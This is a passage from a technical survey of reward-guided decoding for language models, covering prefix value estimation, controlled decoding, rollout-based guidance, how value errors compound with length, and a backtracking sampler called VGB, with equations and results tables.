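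FaRMA also improved quality. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the base model, average reward on 100 summaries was 0.98 without guidance, 1.46 with ARGS, 1.56 with PARGS and 2.05 with FaRMA. Two methods that retrain the language model reached 2.05 and 2.08. On 50 dialogue prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, a difference within the margin of error. FaRMA changes both the network's output and its training loss, so these comparisons don't show how much the new loss contributed.

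GenARM, which *PARM* (2025) describes, also scores the whole vocabulary at once. Its scorer is itself a language model, with probabilities π_θ, and a text's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens under π_θ. The decoder chooses token a with a probability proportional to

p(a | x) π_θ(a | x)^(1/β).

Because the scorer's probabilities add up to one at each step, reward can't shift freely between tokens as it can in an ordinary reward model. But the rule still uses only the next token's score. To match the exact tilt, it would also have to multiply each candidate token's weight by the average, over the base model's continuations, of π_θ^(1/β) for the rest of the text.

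### Tests with newer models

*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (Wu, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested reward-guided decoding on grammar correction, using a Llama model with one billion parameters and a reward model trained on human judgments of corrections. The older methods showed no benefit. Average reward was 3.02 without guidance, 2.98 with ARGS and 2.96 with PARGS, compared with 3.53 with FaRMA. GPT-5 preferred FaRMA's corrections to the unguided model's 64% of the time. Wu also helped develop FaRMA, so a test by an unconnected group would carry more weight.

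A reward can also improve one measure of quality while damaging another. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tests SEA, which uses the gradient of a reward model to change next-token probabilities directly. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SEA raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 84.0% to 87.8%. But on open-ended requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave SEA's responses an average score of 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the unsteered model's. Lin and Zhang, who propose a competing method, report that SEA often produces incoherent text.

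Other researchers use guidance to find a reward model's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) steers generation, token by token, towards responses that people would reject but the reward model scores highly. Following the reward alone could make the text incoherent, so the method adds a term from the language model to keep it fluent. Some decoders limit the damage by restricting the choice of tokens. *SyRuP* (2026), which guides models to follow their developers' instructions more closely, intervenes only among tokens that are already plausible under the base model.

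Changing the reward can also help. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared ARGS with the original reward and with a reshaped one. In four settings, GPT-4 rated the responses produced with the reshaped reward as equal or better in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Since ties count as successes, the lower figures show little or no improvement.

Despite its faults, simple guidance can be better than none. In Lin and Zhang's tests with a strong 2025 reward model, ARGS raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 44.1% to 51.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. The average score Gemini gave to open-ended responses rose from 8.03 to 8.12. Generating 64 full responses and keeping the one with the highest reward reached 92.8%, 52.5% and 8.67 on the same three measures. ARGS therefore achieved most of that method's gain on the multiple-choice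 questions but little of it on open-ended requests.

The case for guidance also depends on how much computation it adds, which depends on the size of the reward model. For reward-augmented decoding, Deng and Raffel estimated that using GPT-2 Small as the reward model adds only about 3% to the computation for a language model with 65 billion parameters. When the language model was GPT-2 Large, which is far smaller, guidance needed 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding. When the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring ten candidates per token takes roughly as much computation as generating ten more texts.

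## Estimating the value of a prefix by training and by look-ahead

A decoder can avoid misleading prefixes if it scores each prefix by how good the finished text is likely to be. It can estimate this with a network that predicts the final reward, or by generating continuations and scoring them. But a prefix has many possible endings with different rewards, and there is more than one way to combine those rewards into a single score.

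### Three meanings of value

Researchers use the word "value" for at least three quantities:

- The average final reward is the mean of r(y) over the texts that the base model would write from the prefix.
- The soft value is β log V, where V is the mean of exp(r/β) over the same texts. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β puts V back on the scale of the rewards.
- The best reachable reward is the highest r(y) among those texts.

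The soft value is never below the average or above the best reachable reward. It approaches the average as β grows and the best reachable reward as β shrinks. The three can disagree completely about which prefix to prefer, as these invented prefixes show:

| Prefix | Rewards of its endings | Average | Soft value, β = 10 | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.25 | Best reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
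| Steady | always 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Mixed | 4 or −1, equally likely | 1.50 | 1.81 | 3.31 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Long shot | 7 once in 1,000 texts, otherwise 0 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 5.27 | 7 |

The steady prefix has the highest average, the mixed prefix has the highest soft value at β = 1, and the long-shot prefix has the highest reachable reward.

Each quantity is right for a different task. Sampling from the tilted distribution requires the soft value, because multiplying each token's probability by exp(soft value/β) is the exact next-token rule. Finding the text with the highest reward requires the best reachable reward, and greedy decoding with that score never rules out the best text. The average final reward is right for a decoder that chooses one token and then lets the base model write the rest without steering. Most decoders that use the average keep steering at every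 later token, so the average describes continuations they won't write.

The average reward is popular because it is easy to estimate from samples. The best reachable reward is much harder to estimate, because when only a rare ending earns a high reward and the rest earn zero, the sampled endings will usually all earn zero.

### Exact values and beam search

A decoder can do badly even with exact values if it uses them for the wrong task. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a form of beam search that keeps the prefixes with the highest values instead of the most probable ones. In a 20-bit version of their example, the base model picks each bit by a fair coin toss. Every text that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise.

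Ten zeros in a row have a probability of 1/1,024. The average final reward is therefore 1/1,024 after a first 0 and 1/512 after a first 1, and it stays the same until the eleventh bit. By the tenth bit, 512 prefixes start with 1, and all of them rank above every prefix that starts with 0. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes has by then dropped every text that could earn a reward of 1, so it ends with a reward of 1/512.

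A sampler can use the same values to draw each text with probability proportional to p(y) r(y). It starts with 0 a third of the time, and the values then lead it to ten final zeros, so its average reward is just over 1/3. Beam search fails because it ranks branches by their average reward when it needs to rank them by their best outcome, and it discards the lower-ranked branch altogether.

The soft value can cause the same failure. In a second example, texts that start with 1 earn a reward of 1/2, and β is about 0.08 for 20-bit texts. Beam search always earns 1/2, while samples from the tilted distribution average about 0.67. If β is small enough, the soft value is close to the best reachable reward and beam search succeeds. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search earns more than sampling in some other cases, so neither method is always better at finding high rewards.

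### Learning values from finished texts

The usual way to train a value network needs only finished texts and their rewards:

1. Take a set of prompts and let the base model write a full text for each.
2. Score each finished text.
3. Cut each text after every token, and label each of the resulting prefixes with the score of the whole text.
4. Train a network to predict the label from the prefix, by minimising the squared error.

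A text of 300 tokens gives 300 training examples, one for each prefix, all labelled with the text's final reward. Many of these labels are misleading, because a good opening can have a bad ending, but as in reward-augmented decoding, the best prediction for a prefix is the mean of its labels. If a prefix occurs four times in the data, with final rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 3, the best prediction is 0.75. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average final reward for each prefix. In practice, a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

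The same procedure can estimate V if the labels are exp(r/β) instead of r. In the example with four texts and β = 1, the best prediction is 5.77, which corresponds to a soft value of 1.75. Training becomes difficult when β is small, because the few texts with the highest rewards dominate it. With β = 0.1, for example, the label for a reward of 3 is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this problem because the labels are ones and zeros, and their average is V.

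### Controlled decoding

*Controlled Decoding* is an influential early example of this approach. Mudgal and colleagues defined the value of a prefix as its average final reward and proved that, for each next token, the best trade-off between this value and drift from the base model is to choose token a with a probability proportional to

p(a | x) exp(λ s(xa)),

where s is the value and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The proof covers one token at a time, with the base model writing the rest. Because the rule uses the average instead of the soft value, it differs from the exact tilt, and Mudgal and colleagues note that their objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts.

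They compared two ways to train the scorer. The first, CD-FUDGE, is the regression described above. Its loss for a text y with T tokens is

½ Σ (s(y₁ … y_t) − r(y))², summed over t = 1, …, T.

The second, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with the average score one token later:

½ Σ (s(y₁ … y_t) − v_t)², where v_t = Σ p(a | y₁ … y_t) s(y₁ … y_t a), summed over all tokens a.

At the end of the text, v_t is the actual reward r(y). Training treats v_t as fixed while it adjusts the score of the current prefix. The rewards therefore determine the scores of finished texts, which gradually determine the scores of earlier prefixes. FaRMA, described in the previous section, works the same way but takes the maximum over next tokens instead of the average.

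CD-FUDGE's labels are correct on average but noisy, since each reflects only one ending, and its training texts must come from the base model. CD-Q can train on text from any source, and its labels average over every possible next token. However, those labels are predictions, so errors about later prefixes spread to earlier ones.

Mudgal and colleagues also used the scorer in two ways. The token-wise decoder applies the rule above to the whole vocabulary at each token. The blockwise decoder samples K continuations of M tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the text ends. This resembles best-of-n, which generates n full texts and keeps the one with the highest reward, but blockwise decoding chooses every M tokens, so it can show a user the first block before generating the rest.

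The first experiment rewarded a small Google model for response length, which a program can measure without error. Blockwise CD-Q with six candidates matched best-of-50 in response length and KL divergence from the base model. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that its noisier predictions are the cause.

Improving helpfulness and harmlessness was harder. Token-by-token guidance helped little. Blockwise guidance with either scorer raised the win rate over the base model substantially but did not match best-of-n. Blockwise CD-Q also fell short of best-of-n on summaries. Part of the problem was that the scorers were less accurate than the reward model that had provided their training labels, even on finished responses, where there was no ending left to predict. Mudgal and colleagues found that the scorers gave the higher score to the response people preferred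 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, changed both the training loss and the positions at which the decoder applies the score. They object that ordinary regression gives every prefix of a text the same label. Their aggregate loss compares only the average score with the reward:

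((1/T) Σ s(y₁ … y_t) − r(y))², summed over t = 1, …, T inside the bracket.

This lets scores vary within a text, but it doesn't determine what they should be. For a three-token text with a reward of 3, the score sequences (3, 3, 3), (1, 3, 5) and (9, 0, 0) all have zero loss. Training a reward model only on finished texts also leaves the scores of prefixes largely undetermined. Ordinary regression has noisy labels, but it does have a definite target.

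The aggregate loss nevertheless gave better results. Hu and colleagues trained scorers on existing datasets of prompts and responses, then used them to steer every token of two small base models. They tested 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general requests from AlpacaEval. A separate reward model gave these average scores:

| Method | Harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B | General requests, Qwen3-1.7B | General requests, Llama-3.2-1B |
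|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.5 | −21.2 | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| Transfer Q (rollouts) | −4.5 | −18.4 | −2.9 | −18.7 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −17.3 | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Learned values, ordinary loss | 13.0 | −6.4 | 3.1 | −12.4 |
| Learned values, aggregate loss | 16.3 | −3.8 | 5.5 | −8.5 |

Learned values beat the older methods, ARGS and Transfer Q, by a wide margin, but the comparison is uneven. The value scorers were trained using an eight-billion-parameter reward model, while the older methods used smaller reward models that matched the size of the language model. The judge also belongs to the same series as all of these reward models.

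Hu and colleagues report that the ordinary loss produced nearly uniform scores after the first few positions, while the aggregate loss produced more varied scores that dropped where they had damaged a text. Nearly uniform scores can still be correct, because the true value barely changes at most positions if most tokens hardly affect the outcome.

To decide where to steer, they used the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

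E = −Σ p(a | x) log p(a | x), summed over all tokens a.

If E is above a threshold, the decoder multiplies the probabilities of the most likely tokens by the exponentials of their scores and renormalises. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The best threshold was usually about 1.0. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and an even choice among three has 1.10, so the decoder steers roughly where three or more tokens are plausible. Hu and colleagues also tried steering at random positions, at the start of the response, and where the model's attention reached far back in the text, but choosing positions by entropy worked best.

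Results usually peaked when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of the tokens. In most settings, steering about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering 20% to 40% of the tokens let Qwen3 base models match or beat their officially fine-tuned versions on most of the benchmarks. Steered Llama base models matched their fine-tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, partly because the steered text was less fluent.

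With exact soft values, leaving some tokens unsteered could never improve the trade-off between reward and drift. It often did here, which suggests that the scores contained a lot of error. Where the base model is nearly certain of the next token, the main effect an erroneous score can have is to force in an unlikely one.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some positions with low entropy still matter. In the previous example, one token has a probability of 99% and a 20% chance of success, while the alternative has a probability of 1% and a 90% chance of success. The entropy at that position is only 0.06, so a decoder with this threshold would not check the alternative.

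### Rollouts during decoding

A decoder can also estimate values without training a scorer, by completing the text several times from each candidate token and scoring the results. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Transfer Q* to address the mismatch between steered and unsteered continuations. They argued that the completions should come from a model that already writes high-reward texts, because the decoder will keep steering after it chooses the token. Many models fine-tuned to write such texts are freely available.

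At each step, their decoder does the following:

1. It takes ten candidate next tokens from the fine-tuned model.
2. It lets the fine-tuned model complete the text once from each candidate.
3. It scores the ten finished texts with the reward model.
4. It multiplies each candidate's probability under the fine-tuned model by exp(r/α), with α = 1, and draws the next token from the result.

The decoder then discards the completions and starts again for the next token. If the available model was fine-tuned for a different reward, the decoder also weights each completion to correct for the difference.

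Chakraborty and colleagues aim to estimate the best reachable reward, and they approximate it by the average reward of the fine-tuned model's texts. If that model samples from the tilted distribution, this average lies between the soft value and the best reachable reward. For the long shot in the table above, at β = 1, the average is 3.66 and the soft value is 0.74. The average is higher because it leaves out the penalty for departing from the base model. The decoder also applies the reward to probabilities that already reflect it, so its tilt is stronger than the fine-tuned model's. For rewards between 0 and r_max, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the total drift from the model before fine-tuning by (1/β + T/α) r_max, where the T/α term comes from decoding and grows with the length T.

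GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts in each of three settings. It rated the new method at least as good as the fine-tuned model alone in 70% to 77% of comparisons, and at least as good as controlled decoding in 65% to 67%. Ties count as successes in both cases. The version of controlled decoding was also an approximation without a trained scorer, so the result says little about learned values. One of the displayed responses shows the limits of such a reward. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, the method wrote confidently that each term is three times the one before. (Each is twice the one before plus 2, so the next is 126.)

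Rollouts need a great deal of computation. For a 200-token response, completing ten candidates at every step takes about 199,000 extra tokens. Best-of-n could use the same computation to choose among nearly a thousand full responses. In tests by Hu and colleagues, steering with rollouts improved responses to harmful requests but made responses to general requests worse than they were without steering. They attribute the worse responses to the high variance of the rollout estimates.

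*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) steers text under constraints on several rewards. It estimates token values with rollouts from a separate fine-tuned model for each reward.

### Why a few rollouts misjudge the average

The reward from a single rollout depends on both the quality of the token and the ending that happened to be sampled after it. Suppose two tokens are equally good, and each leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, the first token's rollout scores 2 and the second's scores 0. Weighting by exp(r) then favours the first token by more than seven to one, even though the decoder may go on to generate a different ending from the one that scored 2.

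More rollouts reduce this noise, but slowly when a few rare endings dominate the average. At β = 1, the long shot has V = 2.10, more than half of which comes from the one ending in a thousand with a reward of 7. Ten rollouts miss that ending 99% of the time and give an estimate of 1. If one of the ten finds it, the estimate is about 111. The estimate is correct on average, but a decoder has only one estimate when it chooses a token. It would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of sampling the rare ending at least once. At β = 0.25, missing that ending makes the estimate too low by a factor of more than a billion.

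Taking the logarithm of an estimate of V adds a systematic error. With one rollout, the estimate of the soft value β log V is β log exp(r/β), which equals the final reward r. Averaging many such estimates therefore gives the average final reward, whatever β is, rather than the soft value.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the consequences for image generators, which turn random noise into an image through many small steps. Guidance nudges each step in the direction that most increases log V, and practical systems estimate V from a few predicted final images.

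Their simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose the generator's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target point, and β = 1. The exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.33. Guidance from one sample moves the mean 108% of the way and reduces the variance to 0.14. The guided outputs are therefore too similar to one another and too far from what the generator would normally produce, even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

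The guidance is too strong because it uses the average final reward instead of the soft value. The average leaves out later steering, which can still correct an early deviation from the target, so it overstates how much the deviation matters. In the two-token tree, the same substitution made the guidance too weak, so the direction of the error depends on the shape of the reward.

For a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, multiplying the guidance by 1/(1 + 2v/β) corrects the error exactly, where v is the remaining variance of the final output. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping, and it needs no extra samples. In the example, the factor rises from one third at the start to one at the end.

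Using more samples helps much less. The results with k samples provably differ from those with one sample by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling that limit from its value at k = 8 would take 4,096 samples.

Another error appears when good outputs lie far from where generation is heading. Suppose half the outputs are near one point and half near another, and every output on the wrong side loses the same amount of reward, R. Under the exact tilt, an output is on the right side with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), or 88% if R = 2β. Under guidance with any finite number of samples, the probability is 50%, because small changes to an image don't change its reward on either side. Running the guided generator three times and keeping the best result raises this to 87.5%.

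They found both errors in an experiment with points on a checkerboard, where the reward was highest near one spot:

| Method | Average reward | Spread of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance with 1 sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance with 8 samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided runs | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided runs | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 guided runs, with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

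Dandapanthula and Boffi report that eight samples barely improved on one, while a second complete run brought the outputs close to the exact tilt. Four runs without damping overshot it. In tests with FLUX.1, a large image generator, a reward for blue images washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the fur stayed orange while the background turned blue.

The 50% result doesn't carry over to text decoders, because they compare tokens directly and don't need the reward to change smoothly. The problem of rare endings still applies, because a decoder with only a few rollouts per token will usually undervalue a prefix whose best endings are unlikely.

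### Values stored in a model's weights

Fine-tuning can move the work of looking ahead into training. If a fine-tuned model reaches the optimum of the objective J, it samples from the tilted distribution q. Its next-token probabilities then reflect the rewards of every possible continuation, so ordinary sampling needs neither a scorer nor rollouts.

Such a model also provides values. Rearranging the exact rule, q(a | x) = p(a | x) V(xa)/V(x), gives

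β log(q(a | x) / p(a | x)) = β log V(xa) − β log V(x).

The left side compares the probability of one token in the fine-tuned and original models. The right side is the change in soft value when that token is added. These changes, summed over all the tokens of a prefix, equal its soft value minus a constant. In the two-token tree, the probability of starting with B rises from 30% to 71%. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.86, which equals log V(B) minus log Z.

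Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this idea to direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of responses. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/p(y⁻))),

where π is the model in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss includes only whole texts, like the loss of an ordinary reward model. But π is a probability distribution, and the probabilities of whole texts determine the probability of every next token. If training gets the whole texts right, the token-level values must be right too.

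Real training is imperfect, so Rafailov and colleagues looked at the log-ratios directly. One example was a summary of a post by someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000. They changed the offer in the summary to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios were low at both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only a few displayed examples.

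By the same algebra, ordinary beam search on the ideal fine-tuned model is already value-guided. It ranks continuations in exactly the same order as a search that adds up rewards and log-probabilities under the original model, plus the soft value of the last prefix.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Keeping five partial texts instead of one raised its win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10% to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became far too long and the win rate fell. The growing length is more likely to come from errors in the learned reward, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, than from beam search's preference for the most probable text. That preference can lead to poor text even under an accurate model, but in translation, wider beams made texts shorter.

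The log-ratio can also steer a different model. Some methods fine-tune a small model and then multiply a large model's next-token probabilities by

(π_small(a | x) / p_small(a | x))^c,

where c sets the strength. Rafailov and colleagues show that this amounts to guidance by the small model's values. It avoids fine-tuning the large model, but the values describe how the small model would continue. Changing c doesn't produce an exact tilt of a different strength either, because the decoder still renormalises at every step.

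Even when training has gone wrong, the ratio of two language models is still the exact V for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such consistent errors do not build up as a text gets longer, while the errors of a separately trained scorer can.

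## How errors in value estimates grow with length, and what backtracking repairs

With the exact prefix value V, a decoder can sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time. In practice it has only an estimate, V̂, which it uses at every token, so small errors can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues built two small examples in which this happens, then designed a decoder that can delete tokens as well as add them.

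### A small bias toward one letter

In the first example, a text has H letters, and the base model picks each one from a, b and c with equal probability. A text passes if it contains no c, so the target gives every string of a's and b's the same probability. The estimate V̂ is exact except after an a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

If ε = 0.1, no estimate is ever off by more than 10%. But the decoder now picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every position. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the chance variation in their number grows only as √H. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability in the wrong place, therefore grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches 1:

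| Letters | Average number of a's | Correct average | Standard deviation | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.98 |

The cause is the failed cancellation described earlier for token-by-token rules. The total after an a is too low to cancel the inflated score, so each a leaves some excess weight. A text of 100 a's is about 105 times too probable.

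Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the loss on the objective J is at most 2βH log(1 + ε). For fixed β and ε, this bound grows linearly with the length H.

### A value that arrives one step late

In the second example, each text is a string of bits, and the base model generates each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s in the text, and β = 1/H. Each 1 therefore multiplies a text's weight by e, so each bit is 1 with probability about 73% under the tilted distribution. The value estimate for a prefix is the exact value of the prefix with its last bit removed.

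This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it gives both candidates for the next bit the same score, so the decoder reproduces the base model. At every length, the decoder's average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and its score on J is 0.50 instead of 0.62.

The late estimate is still useful because, once a bit is in place, the scores at the next step show whether it was a good choice. A decoder that can only add tokens can't use this information to undo a bad choice.

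### Errors that do not build up

An estimate avoids this compounding if it is the exact value for some reward, even the wrong one. Such an estimate is consistent, meaning that the value of each prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The step totals then cancel, and the decoder samples each text y with probability p(y) V̂(y) / V̂(empty prefix). Only the estimates for finished texts matter, and if those are within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, each text's probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the correct one, regardless of length.

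The biased estimate in the letter example is inconsistent because after an a it is 1.1 times the true value, while its average over the prefix's extensions is only 1.05 times the true value. Suppose instead that the reward itself were wrong, giving 1.1 to passing texts that end in a and 1 to other passing texts. The exact value for this reward is 1.05 times the original value at every unfinished prefix without a c. A decoder that used it would choose a and b with equal probability until the last letter, and its distance from the target would be 0.024 whether the text had ten letters or 10,000.

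The ratio of two language models' probabilities is always consistent, as the previous section explained, but a separate network trained by regression is not guaranteed to be. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why earlier work found such ratios more effective for token-level guidance. They add that consistent values may be harder to learn.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give a similar bound for errors in whole-text scores. They multiply the base model's probability for a solution by s(y)^α, where s(y) is the estimated probability that the solution is correct and α sets the strength of the tilt. If log s(y) is off by at most δ for every text, the tilted distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most

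tanh(αδ/2).

The bound doesn't depend on the length H, but it depends heavily on how strong the tilt is. For scores within 10% of the truth, the bound is 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.44 at α = 10, the setting with the highest average accuracy in the paper's main experiments.

Length can also increase δ, because Fadeeva and colleagues compute s(y) by multiplying scores for the individual steps of a solution. Errors of 1% in each of 50 steps can add up to a δ of about 0.5. The bound also describes the target distribution, which their decoder only approximates. At each step, the decoder draws up to five candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability based on its scores. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them by weight. The bound on the error from this shortcut grows in proportion to the number of steps. The decoder rejected all five candidates in 46% of steps at α = 1 and 71%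 at α = 20.

Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but their sampler was comparatively robust, especially on science questions, where beam search lost more accuracy. The result supports sampling over maximisation when scores are noisy, but it does not measure how errors grow with length.

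### A walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' decoder is called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats the possible prefixes as a tree, in which each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and wanders through the tree at random. From a prefix x, each step works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, the decoder stays where it is.
2. Otherwise, it gives each possible next token a the weight p(a | x) V̂(xa), as ordinary guidance does.
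3. It gives the deletion of the last token the weight V̂(x).
4. It chooses among these moves with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The decoder has nothing to delete at the empty prefix, and deletion is its only move from a finished text. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the text it has reached if that text is finished, and otherwise starts again.

With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(x), which is also the weight for deletion, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Errors in V̂ usefully disturb this balance. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, 51.2% of the moves after an a are deletions, compared with 48.8% after a b, so the walk more often removes the letter whose value V̂ overestimates. The effect is stronger with the late estimate, where the walk still adds 0s and 1s equally often but goes back in 65% of its moves after a 0 and only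 41% after a 1.

The method generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk used approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample them uniformly, and it too avoided the build-up of errors that affected earlier methods.

### Why the finished texts have the right probabilities

For the link between a prefix x and its extension xa, we multiply the weight of each move by the base probability of the prefix where it starts. The forward move then has a weight of p(x) × p(a | x) V̂(xa), which equals p(xa) V̂(xa). The backward move has a weight of p(xa) × V̂(xa), so each link has a single weight that applies in both directions. In the long run, a walk of this kind visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links.

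A finished text y has only one link, to the prefix without its last token, and that link has weight p(y) V̂(y). If the decoder sets V̂(y) to the exact reward factor exp(r(y)/β), then in the long run the walk visits finished texts in exact proportion to their probabilities under the tilted distribution. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect how quickly the walk moves around the tree and how much of its time it spends on finished texts, but they don't change these proportions.

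Staying put half the time does not change these proportions either. If the walk moved at every step, it would always be at an even length after an even number of steps and at an odd length after an odd number, so its distribution would never settle.

### What the guarantee costs

A walk that is equally likely to step forward or back typically gets only about √T tokens from its start in T steps, so covering H tokens takes about H² steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps are enough to bring the finished texts close to the tilted distribution. The proof requires exact rewards for finished texts and estimates within a factor of 1 + ε for every unfinished prefix. The estimates can be poor, since even if they are only accurate to within a factor of two, this bound is 16 times what it would be with exact estimates.

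Even with exact values, the walk spends only 1/(2H) of its time on finished texts. It may have to restart about H times, for a total of roughly H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts brings this back to H², and Rohatgi and colleagues think such walks may be unable to do better. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, where ordinary guidance needs a thousand. Adding and deleting blocks of 50 tokens would reduce H to 20 and H² to 400. But the decoder cannot list every possible block, so it has to find good ones by sampling from the base model, which gets harder as the blocks get longer.

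Decoding also needs stricter accuracy than value training provides. Regression makes the average squared error small, which is not enough where V itself is tiny. Suppose only one 40-bit string passes. An estimate that is zero for the first 20 bits and exact afterwards is never off by more than one in a million, but a decoder would have to try about a million 20-bit beginnings to find the right one. A small average relative error over the base model's texts is not enough either, because the tilt may favour prefixes that the base model rarely produces.

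A second theorem requires the relative errors to be small only on average over texts from the tilted distribution, and it allows inexact final rewards. The number of steps then grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for a share δ of the tilted distribution, no text is more than 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times too rare. With H = 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000. But the factor grows only in proportion to H, whereas under ordinary guidance it can grow exponentially.

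### Tests on letters and bits

The version of VGB in the experiments returns the first finished text that the walk reaches. This saves many steps, but the theorems do not cover it. The first finished text still follows the tilted distribution when the values are exact, but it can be biased when they are not. The bias is small in the letter example, where the distance from the target stays below 0.02 at any length with ε = 0.1 and exact final rewards.

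Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the letter task with value networks trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 random texts of five to ten letters. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than the output of token-by-token guidance, and the gap was larger for longer texts. The number of steps VGB took grew roughly as H² when there was plenty of training data, but appeared to grow considerably faster when there was little.

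In another task, training produced late values. The base model writes groups of four or five bits. It picks all but the last bit of each group at random, and the last bit is 0 if the others contain an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise. A text passes if every group ends in 0. The last random bit decides whether a group is good, but networks learn to distinguish odd counts from even ones much more slowly than they learn that a group ending in 1 is bad.

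For part of the training, the network detects a mistake one bit late. A decoder that guesses each deciding bit gets all ten groups right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. VGB can backtrack after a wrong bit because the only possible continuation has a value near zero. During this part of the training, VGB found passing texts in less wall-clock time than token-by-token guidance, and its lead grew with the number of groups.

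### Tests on bracket strings

For the next test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, 32 characters long. Only 20% of the brackets in the training data were round. They then gave the model 16 round brackets to continue, an unusual beginning that it completed correctly just 2.8% of the time. These are some of the results from 3,000 completions per method, using a learned value and no exact check at the end:

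| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 16 candidates, 4 tokens at a time | 90.2% | 53 | 272 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |

Taking the best candidate at each token produced correct strings most often, but nearly all of them were repeats of the same few. VGB was almost as accurate and kept the variety of ordinary sampling. In a related run, token-by-token guidance often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth of 17 positions, and the estimated value fell soon afterwards. A decoder that backtracks can therefore correct many errors well before the end.

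Backtracking took 23 times as many steps as ordinary guidance. The value network also had to be trained on 10,000 completions of this one prefix. At a success rate of 2.8%, those completions would already have included about 280 correct strings.

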